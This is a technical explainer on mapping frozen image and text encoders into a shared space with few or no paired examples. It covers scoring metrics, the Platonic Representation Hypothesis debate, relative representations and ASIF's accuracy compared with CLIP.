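# Aligning separately trained image and text encoders with few or no image-text pairs

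## What does it mean to align an image encoder with a text encoder after training?

An encoder is a trained neural network that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. An image encoder takes a photograph and outputs, say, 768 numbers. A text encoder does the same with a sentence. Each list marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and training arranges the points so that inputs with related content tend to lie in similar directions. Aligning an image encoder with a text encoder means making the points of one space comparable with the points of the other, so that a photograph of a horse lands near "a horse in a field" and far from a sentence about a bus. When the alignment comes after training, both encoders can stay frozen: their weights do not change, and only the connection between them is new. (This geometric sense of "align"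 is separate from "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.)

### Why the raw numbers do not match

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings x and y, it equals x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where x·y is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the cosine is just x·y.

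Suppose an image encoder assigns (1, 0) to a photo of a dog and (0.8, 0.6) to a photo of a cat, while a text encoder assigns (0, 1) to "dog" and (−0.6, 0.8) to "cat". The dog and the cat have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in both spaces, but similarities between the spaces don't show which word matches which photo. The cat photo has a similarity of 0 with "cat" and 0.6 with "dog", so its nearest word is "dog". Rotating the image embeddings by 90 degrees fixes this by placing each photo exactly on its word.

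Nothing in training prevents such a rotation. Rotating all of an encoder's outputs together doesn't change the angles between them, so anything that depends only on those angles works equally well before and after. Which direction carries which information depends on the random starting weights and other chance details of the training run.

Real encoders can also produce lists of different lengths. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses ten sets of embeddings, which range from 768 to 4,096 numbers per item. A cosine can't be computed between lists of different lengths, and when two encoders both produce 768 numbers, it can be computed but means nothing. Unlike the toy encoders, real ones also don't differ by an exact rotation. Any attempt to connect them with few or no pairs depends on how much of their arrangement they share, which has to be measured.

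### Joint training and separate training

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, avoids the problem by training both encoders together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes training from scratch on 400 million pairs, each made up of an image and a text known to belong together. At each step, the training procedure takes a batch of pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text in the batch. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones. The two encoders therefore learn a common space during training.

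This takes a great many pairs. Gröger, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the Structure Guide You* that good paired data is expensive and slow to collect in fields such as healthcare and biology. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue in *DINOv2* that captions are also limited as training data, since a caption only approximates what an image contains and an encoder that learns from captions may not capture pixel-level details.

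Their own encoder, DINOv2, learns from images alone, an approach called self-supervised learning. It uses two versions of one network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same image. Each outputs a vector of scores, which a further step converts into probabilities. Training pushes the student's probabilities p_s towards the teacher's p_t by reducing −Σ p_t log p_s. It also hides some patches of the image from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so training needs no external labels.

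Most of the 142 million training images came from a pool of 1.2 billion web images. Oquab and colleagues selected the ones that looked similar to images in curated collections such as ImageNet-22k, without using text or metadata. Human categories still influenced the selection, because people built ImageNet around a list of nouns, but the network was never given captions or class names.

The text encoder is a sentence encoder. A common choice is all-mpnet-base-v2 (MPNet for short), which takes only text as input and assigns nearby embeddings to sentences with similar meanings.

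*DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) notes that vision models like DINOv2 have no interface with language, which makes them harder to interpret. A researcher can find that two photographs have nearly the same embedding and guess what they have in common, but nothing in the model connects the direction they share to a word. Alignment adds this connection by mapping image embeddings into the text space, where the researcher can look up the nearest text embeddings and read the corresponding texts. Those texts can still misdescribe the vision model, for example if the map is inaccurate. Alignment also makes it possible to search a photo collection by typing a sentence, or to sort images into classes without labelled examples.

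### Many pairs, few pairs, no pairs

Methods for building the tie differ mainly in how much known correspondence they need.

With many image-text pairs, one can freeze the image encoder and train a text encoder to match it. *DINOv2 Meets Text* does this for DINOv2. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a newer self-supervised encoder, does the same but adds two trainable layers on top of the frozen image encoder. This avoids training an image encoder from scratch, but the text encoder still learns from a large collection of pairs.

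If both encoders stay frozen, there is much less to learn, so training needs fewer pairs. Gröger and colleagues trained only lightweight functions on top of the two encoders, using the 80,000 pairs in the training set of MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs. CLIP used 400 million pairs, 5,000 times as many. There is no agreed limit on what counts as "few". Gröger and colleagues call tens of thousands of pairs limited data, while *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) varies the number from 0 to 1,000 and focuses on 100 or fewer.

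Alignment with zero pairs is called unpaired. It still needs both images and texts, usually thousands of each, but it uses no information about which text goes with which image. Yin and colleagues split the 82,783 COCO training items at random into two halves, then kept only the images from one half and only the texts from the other, so that no image used in the fitting had its own caption among the fitting texts. In one of their tests, Schnaus and colleagues took the images from COCO and the texts from a different dataset, Stanford Paragraph Captions, so that there were no true pairs to find.

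The two collections still have to be about similar things. Both halves of COCO cover similar everyday scenes, and even the paragraph captions are careful descriptions of photographs. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that much web text does not describe anything visible, and that this limits their approach on noisier data.

Scoring an alignment also requires some known pairs. Yin and colleagues scored theirs on 40,504 held-out COCO pairs, which they had also used during development. They used no pairs to fit the alignment, but known pairs helped shape the method, and someone with truly unmatched collections would not have that help.

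### How researchers score an alignment

Gröger and colleagues state the goal as a condition. Let f₁ carry image embeddings and f₂ carry text embeddings into a common space. For true pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), alignment holds when

sim(f₁(xᵢ), f₂(yᵢ)) ≥ sim(f₁(xᵢ), f₂(yⱼ)) for every j ≠ i,

where sim is a similarity such as the cosine. In words, no image lies closer to another image's caption than to its own. Actual maps meet the condition for some images and miss it for others, and the common scores count either how often they miss or by how much.

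Retrieval at rank 1, often written R@1, is the share of query images whose own caption comes first when the captions are sorted by similarity to the image. It can also be measured from captions to images, and the two directions usually give different results.

FOSCTTM, short for "fraction of samples closer than the true match", measures how far the right caption is from the top of the ranking. For each image, it takes the fraction of wrong captions that rank above the right one, then averages over images. A perfect map scores 0 and a random one 0.5.

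We can compare two hypothetical maps using three photos and eleven captions, where each photo has one right caption and ten wrong ones.

| Photo | Wrong captions above the right one, map A | Wrong captions above the right one, map B |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 0 | 2 |
| Bus | 1 | 2 |
| Bedroom | 5 | 2 |
| **Retrieval at rank 1** | **1 of 3** | **0 of 3** |
| **FOSCTTM** | **0.2** | **0.2** |

For map A the three fractions are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and for map B all three are 0.2. Both average to a FOSCTTM of 0.2, but only map A ranks one of the correct captions first.

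The two scores can differ much more on a long list, because FOSCTTM is a fraction and doesn't depend on the list's length. A score of 0.01 means that one wrong caption ranks ahead of the right one if there are 100 captions, and 400 do if there are 40,000. The best unpaired method that Yin and colleagues tested scored 0.0099 on their 40,504 COCO pairs, which means that about 400 wrong captions ranked ahead of the right one on average. Their cutoff for a failed alignment, 0.05, corresponds to about 2,000 wrong captions.

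A minority of photos with thousands of wrong captions ahead of their own can produce an average of 400, as the bedroom does on a small scale for map A, even when many other photos have few or none ahead. One therefore has to measure the rank-1 score as well as the FOSCTTM. Yin and colleagues measured both, using a different photo collection for the rank-1 score, Flickr30k, with 1,000 images and five captions for each. Their method put one of an image's own captions first among the 5,000 in 22.0% of cases, and put the right image first for a caption in 18.9%. These figures average over twelve combinations of encoders and the COCO score over 21, so the comparison is loose. Guessing would succeed about once in a thousand tries, so the map carries a great deal of information, although its first answer is still wrong about four times out of five.

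Many of the errors are near misses. For a photo of two tall buses in a street, the top-ranked caption from one of the maps described a bus pulling up to a group of people. For a photo of men on horseback, it described a mare and her foal. The third caption for the buses mentioned a double-decker on a city street, which fits the photo but still counts as an error because the caption belongs to another image. With tens of thousands of captions of everyday scenes, some wrong ones will always fit about as well as the right one, so a score of exactly 0 is probably unattainable. Schnaus and colleagues report 0.0006 for a large CLIP model on COCO, which is a more sensible benchmark than 0. On a list of 40,504 captions, that score would still leave about 24 wrong ones ahead of the right one.

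Zero-shot classification is less demanding than finding one caption among thousands. The map has to pick the right class name for an image from a fixed list, with no training on labelled images of those classes. CLIP's method is to write a short text such as "A photo of a {label}." for every class, embed these texts, and give each image the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. CLIP classified 76.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Yin and colleagues write 18 such texts for each class and average their embeddings, which makes the result depend less on the wording of any single text. Some papers report top-5 accuracy, which is higher because it counts an answer as right if the true class is among the five nearest.

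A zero-shot accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the classes. Guessing gets 10% right with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand, but it also matters how similar the classes are. With their 80,000 pairs and a linear map, Gröger and colleagues reached 92.6% on STL-10, which has ten classes such as ship, horse and truck, and 24.7% on ImageNet. The same method reached only 13.2% on Oxford-IIIT Pets, which has 37 classes. Those classes are breeds of cat and dog, and a map can put every dog photo near the word "dog" and still be of little use for telling a beagle from a basset hound.

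## Why would two separately trained encoders arrange things alike?

A rotation can align two spaces only if they already have much the same shape. Photographs and sentences are often about the same things, which is an indirect reason to expect similar shapes even when the image encoder never receives text and the text encoder never receives images. For example, a dog is more like a wolf than like a bus, both in how it looks and in how people write about it. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers reached different conclusions about how similar the spaces are, partly because they measured different things.

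### Measuring whether two arrangements agree

Take n items, each with an image x and a text y that describes it. The image encoder f gives a table of similarities between its own embeddings, and the text encoder g gives another:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ)  and  L(i, j) = g(yᵢ)·g(yⱼ).

Such a table is called a kernel. It has n rows and n columns however long the embeddings are, so encoders with 768 and 4,096 numbers per item give tables of the same size. Rotating a space doesn't change its kernel. If two kernels are identical, some rotation or reflection maps one set of embeddings exactly onto the other, after padding the shorter embeddings with zeros.

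Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, compares the whole tables. From every entry one subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table. With K̄ and L̄ for the centred tables,

CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² · Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all i and j. This is the cosine similarity of the two centred tables, each read as one long list. It is 1 when they are the same up to scale and 0 when they have nothing in common.

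Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares only the items closest to each other. Each item has k nearest neighbours among the images and k among the texts, and its score is the fraction of the k that appear in both lists. The overlap is the average of these scores over all n items. Unrelated encoders score about k/(n − 1).

The two measures can disagree badly. Suppose there are three animals and three vehicles, with these similarities:

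| Items | Similarity between images | Similarity between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf; bus and lorry | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wolf and cat; lorry and car | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dog and cat; bus and car | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Any animal and any vehicle | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No item has the same nearest neighbour in both spaces, so the overlap at k = 1 is 0. For example, the dog photo is closest to the wolf photo, while the word "dog" is closest to "cat". At k = 2 the overlap is 1, because both lists contain the other two members of the group. CKA is 0.98, because the large difference between 0.1 and the other values outweighs the small differences within a group.

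If the similarity between animal and vehicle words rises from 0.1 to 0.6, each word keeps the same neighbours, so the overlap doesn't change, but CKA drops to 0.88. So CKA can be nearly perfect when close neighbours disagree, while neighbour overlap doesn't measure distances, the order within each list or anything beyond the k-th neighbour.

Both scores require row i of one table to describe the same thing as row i of the other. Shuffling the captions lowers either score to its chance level, although neither encoder has changed. Nobody can compute the scores on unpaired collections, because the correct row order is unknown. Someone without pairs therefore has to assume, based on results from other data, that the two encoders arrange things alike. Testing whether a high CKA goes with successful unpaired alignment also requires known pairs.

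### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the premise. They proposed that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only by its shadows, which correspond here to images and texts.

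Part of the argument is informal. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to reach the best solution if there is one. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which further reduces the number of solutions they are likely to reach.

The formal part concerns an idealised world of separate events. An encoder learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. Under certain conditions, its best solution satisfies

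f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that observations a and b occur together and c is a constant. The logarithm is positive when the two occur together more often than chance would have it. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one text, the probabilities are the same for both, and so are the kernels up to the constant.

The argument depends on that one-to-one condition, which real captions don't meet. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information shared by the two inputs limits how closely the encoders can agree.

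Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from WIT, a Wikipedia dataset, and measured how many of an image's 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in a language model. They preferred this measure to CKA because CKA also counts how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. For each pair of models, they compared all the layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. The top score was 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with 0.1 out of 10 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

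### Correcting for the size of the models

Bigger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they learned, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. The first is width, the number of entries in an embedding. With a limited number of items, even random, unrelated embeddings correlate slightly by chance. For CKA, these chance correlations add up to a baseline that grows with d/n, the width divided by the number of items, which reached 8 in the paper's data. The second is depth. If the reported score is the best among all pairs of layers, a model with more layers has more chances to get a high score by luck.

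Their correction is to shuffle the captions many times and repeat the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best layers. This shows what scores arise when there is no relation at all. They take the value τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s as

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

If τ is 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

They applied the correction to 204 combinations of vision and language models on the same kind of Wikipedia data. Linear CKA's correlation with the ranking of the language models by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that registers only very close items showed no agreement after the correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and named this the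 Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Another reason to distrust raw CKA is that it can be higher between untrained networks than between trained ones. In an experiment with language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a score of 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones.

The correction mostly removed a trend, though, and someone who wants to connect two particular encoders needs those two to agree well enough, whether or not the trend holds. The finding about distances matters more for them, because a rotation keeps all distances. If two encoders agree on neighbours but not on distances, no rotation can fit exactly, however many pairs are available.

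### Larger collections and closer neighbours

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, and the tenth may not be very close. In a sparse collection, two encoders can pick the same neighbour because there is no closer item to pick. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million captioned images. Between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap of the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

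They give the example of a photograph of a car. With enough photographs to choose from, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose. The two models therefore pick different neighbours, although both are good.

This does not happen to every pair of models in a large collection, since two vision models or two language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. The overlap between images and texts also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the collection, always taking the nearest 1%. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. On this reading, the neighbourhoods that survived the correction by Gröger, Wen and Brbić are coarse too, since they also contained about 1% of the items.

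*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains such disagreements by ranking criteria for agreement from strict to loose. The Platonic hypothesis is that encoders agree by the strictest criterion, but most of the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the loose end.

In a second experiment, Koepke and colleagues used the ImageNet validation images with long machine-written captions. They added a third measure, the rank correlation between the two encoders' lists of pairwise distances, which is sensitive to the full ordering of those distances. They compared each image-text score with the score between two vision models. CKA reached 83–92% of the vision-only score, but the rank correlation reached only 51–58%. Longer captions helped up to 100–250 words but not beyond, so missing detail in the captions can't fully explain the gap.

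The same experiment also suggests that image and text encoders agree substantially, though not completely, on the details within a class. When Koepke and colleagues computed the rank correlation separately inside each class, it was 77–85% of the level between vision models. The proportion was about the same for the average embeddings of whole classes, where the correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also argues that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgements.

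### Replies: better captions and better training pairs

Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend in the original paper did not continue in recent language models. These models scored higher than their predecessors on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their representations were no more similar to DINOv2's.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3. On the Wikipedia data, the correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its neighbour overlap was 0.46. On DOCCI, a set of photographs with careful, detailed human descriptions, it was 0.66. It was still 0.59 when they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length, which suggests that clean captions matter more than long ones. But like the original study,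 they used 1,024 items and 10 neighbours, so they didn't test the objection about larger collections.

Their absolute scores are more useful to someone aligning two encoders. Text-embedding models, which produce one embedding per text as a sentence encoder does, had an overlap above 0.3 with DINOv2 or DINOv3 on both COCO and DOCCI, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. On Wikipedia captions, the best pair of layers from DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B reached only 0.143. The original figure of 0.16 is therefore weak evidence of how well a sentence encoder and DINOv2 agree on ordinary captioned photographs.

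CLIP scored lower on neighbour overlap than these separately trained encoders, although its image and text embeddings are directly comparable and theirs are not. Neighbour overlap measures how similarly the two spaces are arranged internally, not whether an image lies near its own caption. A high score only means that the spaces share structure that a map between them could use.

Herbst and colleagues also found that the agreement was strongest in the later layers but never highest in the last one. A method that uses only the final outputs may therefore be working with less shared structure than the encoders contain. About 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of the agreement, while the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120.

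*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) gives a different reply. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give nearby embeddings to two inputs treated as views of the same thing, while an extra training term stops it from giving every input the same embedding. The paper's theorem makes the idealised assumption that each image and each text fully determines the state of the world behind it. If the training pairs for images connect the same states as the training pairs for texts, the two encoders are trained to solve the same mathematical problem. If that problem has only one best solution up to rotation, their embeddings must match up to a rotation.

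They conclude that the choice of views affects what an encoder learns. Two captions of one scene describe the same thing in different words, so an encoder can learn to match them without retaining the wording. Two fragments of one caption share the wording too, so the encoder may retain it. By this standard, DINOv2 and language models have poor training pairs, because DINOv2 learns from crops of a single photograph and language models predict the next word of a single document.

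A text encoder with 109 million parameters was trained on texts for 940 million web images, with different texts about the same image treated as views of it. Its overlap with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia items was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which has over 600 times as many parameters, and 0.118 for the sentence encoder MPNet. The same network reached 0.111 when trained on the same texts to predict the next word, which is good evidence that training with views raised the overlap.

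The lead over the large models is less certain. One of the four training runs, which used a different setting for the term that prevents collapse, reached only 0.121. In addition, most of the texts came from a captioning system that uses CLIP's image encoder, so they may have introduced some knowledge of how images and words go together.

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) identifies a more serious problem with the theorem itself. If both members of every training pair show exactly the same state, the pairs contain no information about how different states relate. Almost any arrangement of the states is then a best solution, so two encoders can both train perfectly and still arrange the states in unrelated ways. The formal version of the theorem also allows pairs that connect different states, which can avoid this problem, but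 it then has to assume that there is a single best solution, and nobody has checked that assumption for the experiments. Real captions don't determine the state of the world either, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. Li accepts their experiments as evidence about which views work better, which seems right.

Experiments that don't depend on the theorem give some support for a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) studies the direction inside a model that most increases its tendency to output a given word or choose a given class. These directions mostly agreed between language and vision models after a single rotation fitted on a subset of the words.

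### What an aligner can recover

Coarse agreement is enough to put a photo in the right region of the text space, but not to find the right text within that region, as the six animals and vehicles show. Suppose someone has the six photos and the six words without knowing which go together, and looks for the matching that makes the kernels most alike. The true matching has a CKA of 0.98. Swapping "wolf" with "cat" and "lorry" with "car" raises it to exactly 1, so the search would return a wrong matching. Swapping all the animals with all the vehicles doesn't change the score, because both groups have the same internal shape.

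One known pair is enough to tell which group of images matches which group of words, but the similarities within the group still differ between the two encoders. Suppose we know that the dog photo matches the word "dog". The wolf photo has a similarity of 0.9 to the dog photo, but the word with a similarity of 0.9 to "dog" is "cat", so the wolf photo would be matched to "cat". Matching it to the right word would require the two encoders to give close neighbours similar arrangements.

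Real collections have many more groups, and these differ in how they relate to each other, which gives an aligner more information to use. The results so far are consistent with the encoders agreeing mostly on coarse distinctions. The linear map that Gröger, Wen and colleagues fitted in 2025 was far more accurate on classes as different as ships and horses than on breeds of cat and dog. However, the COCO captions used for training probably seldom name a breed, which could explain part of that gap.

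On average, the best unpaired method of Yin and colleagues ranked about 1% of the captions above the right one. Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement at the same scale, but the two measures are different, so this may be a coincidence. The same method's rank-1 score is not strong evidence of finer agreement, because it comes from a much smaller collection, where the right caption often has few close competitors.

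## How do paired anchors make an image comparable with a text?

The embeddings of a photograph and a sentence can't be compared directly because the two encoders use different coordinates, but each can be compared with items of its own kind. With a list of captioned photographs as anchors, one can measure a new photograph's similarity to every photograph on the list and a new sentence's similarity to every caption. This gives two equally long lists of numbers, in which numbers in the same position refer to the same captioned photograph. The two lists can therefore be compared without first finding a rotation between the embedding spaces.

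Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, proposed describing items in this way and called the result a relative representation. The reference items are anchors. If each anchor has a known counterpart in the other space, as a photograph has in its caption, they are paired anchors (the paper's word is "parallel"). For an item x with embedding e(x) and anchors a₁ to aₘ, the relative representation is

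r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), cos(e(x), e(a₂)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₘ))).

It has m entries whether the embedding has 384 numbers or 4,096, so a difference in width between the two encoders is no obstacle.

### An example with three anchors

Suppose the anchors are captioned photos of a dog, a bus and a plate of pasta. We have a new photo of a puppy and two sentences that might describe it.

| Item | Similarity to dog anchor | Similarity to bus anchor | Similarity to pasta anchor |
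|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a puppy | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "A puppy on a lawn" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "A lorry at a depot" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The first row comes from the image encoder alone and the other two from the text encoder alone. The cosine between the photo's row and the first sentence's row is

(0.9·0.8 + 0.2·0.3 + 0.1·0.1) / (√0.86 · √0.74) = 0.79 / 0.798 ≈ 0.99.

For the second sentence it is 0.29 / 0.86 ≈ 0.34, so the photo goes with the puppy sentence. The calculation never multiplies an image embedding by a text embedding.

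The pairs provide all the information about which image goes with which text. Swapping the captions of the dog and the bus would change the two scores to 0.55 and 0.99 and match the puppy with the lorry's description. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which builds on this work, describes known correspondence as what breaks the symmetry between arbitrary coordinate systems. A single known pair removed such a symmetry from the previous section's example of six animals and vehicles.

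### What the cosine ignores

The idea came from an observation about small networks. Moschella and colleagues trained the same autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, several times on handwritten digits. Each run produced nearly the same arrangement of points, but rotated differently.

Such a rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, and so does a reflection or a rescaling. Multiplying every embedding by a positive number s multiplies both the dot product of two embeddings and the product of their lengths by s², so every entry of r(x) stays the same.

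Adding the same vector to every embedding changes the cosines between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation steps inside most networks to keep the embeddings centred. If a particular encoder's embeddings might not be centred, one can subtract their mean, which requires only unpaired items.

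Real encoders also differ by more than a rotation. Every entry of r(x) is an entry of the encoder's kernel, the table of pairwise similarities, so any disagreement between the two kernels carries over to the relative representations. Anchors remove the problem of incompatible coordinates, but an image and its matching text still have to resemble their anchors in similar proportions.

### Tests on words and on photographs

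The paper's clearest test uses two sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, which come from separate training runs on different text. Moschella and colleagues took about 20,000 words that occur in both, drew 300 of them at random as anchors, and computed every word's relative representation in each space. They then used three scores:

- Jaccard similarity takes a word's ten nearest neighbours in each space and divides the number of words on both lists by the number on either.
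- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) looks up the word itself in the other space. It counts 1 if the word comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and then averages.
- The third score is the cosine between the word's two vectors.

They repeated the test on photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with 500 anchors and two image encoders, ViT-base and ViT-small.

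| Comparison | Jaccard | MRR | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, original embeddings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Words, relative, FastText to Word2Vec | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Words, relative, Word2Vec to FastText | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Photos, relative, ViT-base to ViT-small | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Photos, relative, ViT-small to ViT-base | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

The result is very good for words. The word itself nearly always comes first, and a Jaccard score of 0.34 means the two lists of ten share roughly five words.

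For photographs, a high cosine does not guarantee the right match. A photo's two vectors have a cosine of 0.97, higher than for words, yet the first match is often a different photo. This is probably because CIFAR-10 contains thousands of similar pictures of ships and frogs. These have nearly the same similarities to the anchors, so many wrong matches also score 0.97. This test compared two image encoders on identical photos, which should be easier than comparing photos with captions.

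### From images to texts with ASIF

*ASIF* (Norelli, Fumero and colleagues, 2022) applies relative representations to images and texts. It uses every available image-text pair as an anchor, which gives a very large number of anchors, and then discards most of the similarities. It chooses the best text for a new image as follows.

1. Encode both halves of every pair and store the embeddings. The original images and texts are no longer necessary.
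2. Compute the cosine of the new image with every stored image, and the cosine of each candidate text with every stored text. With n stored pairs, each item now has a list of n similarities.
3. Keep the k largest entries in each list and set the rest to zero.
4. Raise the remaining entries to the power p.
5. Divide each list by its length, so that all the lists have length 1.
6. Take the dot product of the image's list with each text's list, and choose the text with the highest result.

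The name comes from the last step, which treats the image's list as if it belonged to the image's ideal caption. Norelli and colleagues set k to 800 and p to 8. In the three-anchor example, keeping the two largest entries and using the same exponent changes the scores from 0.99 and 0.34 to almost exactly 1 and 0.

Step 3 matters a great deal when there are many anchors. Suppose that of 1.6 million stored pairs, 100 have a similarity of 0.9 to the image and the rest have a similarity of 0.1. A wrong text has the same profile, but its 100 close pairs are different ones. The small similarities are so numerous that together they outweigh the large ones, so the image and the wrong text get a cosine of 0.996, barely below the 1 that a perfect text would get. If we keep only the 100 largest entries for each, the wrong text's score falls to 0. In the experiments, a k far below n was always crucial,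 while an exponent other than 1 only sometimes helped.

Steps 3 and 4 also separate ASIF from a linear map. Let aᵢ be the stored image embeddings and bᵢ the embeddings of their captions, all scaled to length 1. Without truncation or an exponent, the dot product of the lists for an image x and a text y is

Σ (x·aᵢ)(bᵢ·y) = x·(My), with M = Σ aᵢbᵢᵀ.

M is a fixed matrix that maps text embeddings into the image space, so before the final scaling, using the anchors is equivalent to applying a single matrix. Fitting a matrix to the same pairs usually works better than this plain sum. With truncation, the procedure is closer to nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an item the label of the most similar stored examples, except that here the label can be any text.

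### Do similar images have similar captions?

ASIF depends on the assumption that similar images have similar captions. Norelli and colleagues checked this on 10,000 pairs. For each pair, they found the 1,000 images most similar to the pair's image among 100,000 captioned images. The captions of those 1,000 images were closer to the pair's own caption than the 100,000 captions were on average, by 0.098 in cosine similarity. The standard deviation was 0.070, so for some pairs there was little or no gap.

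The 1,000 nearest images are 1% of that collection, which is also the scale at which Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement between image and text encoders. ASIF uses 800 of 1.6 million entries, the nearest 0.05%, where the two encoders probably agree less. It can still work, because the right text only has to score higher than the other candidates, even if it doesn't share most of its nearest pairs with the image. In classification, the candidates are a fixed list of class names.

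### Accuracy compared with CLIP and LiT

Norelli and colleagues used the first 1.6 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a collection of web images with the descriptive text that web pages attach to them. They used no more so that the model would fit on a single graphics card. The text encoder was a sentence encoder trained on more than a billion sentences. For images they tried DeiT, which was trained with ImageNet's class labels, and DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, which was trained without labels.

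The table compares the results with published figures for CLIP and LiT, all given as zero-shot accuracy in percent. LiT freezes a trained image encoder and trains a text encoder to match it. Cells are blank where there is no published figure.

| Method | Image-text pairs | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Oxford-IIIT Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 68.6 | 68.7 | 88.9 |
| CLIP | 15 million | 31.3 | | |
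| CLIP, as retrained for the LiT paper | 901 million | 50.6 | 47.9 | 70.3 |
| LiT | 10 million | 66.9 | | |
| LiT | 901 million | 70.1 | 70.9 | 88.1 |
| ASIF with DeiT | 1.6 million | 60.9 | 50.2 | 81.5 |
| ASIF with DINO | 1.6 million | 53.0 | 46.5 | 74.7 |

Norelli and colleagues described this in 2022 as in the same ballpark as CLIP. That is fair for the retrained CLIP, which ASIF beats on ImageNet and Pets with either image encoder, but generous for the original, which scores 7 to 22 points higher than ASIF. The retrained CLIP was also at a disadvantage because its image encoder divides pictures into larger patches than the encoder in the first row.

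The 60.9% on ImageNet is weak evidence of how well the method would connect an image encoder trained without any language. DeiT was trained to separate exactly the 1,000 classes in the test, so the stored pairs only had to supply their names. When Norelli and colleagues kept the text encoder but replaced DeiT with a vision transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, accuracy fell to 55.4% on ImageNet and 71.5% on Pets, but rose to 63.3% on CIFAR-100. The choice of image encoder can therefore change accuracy by ten points or more.

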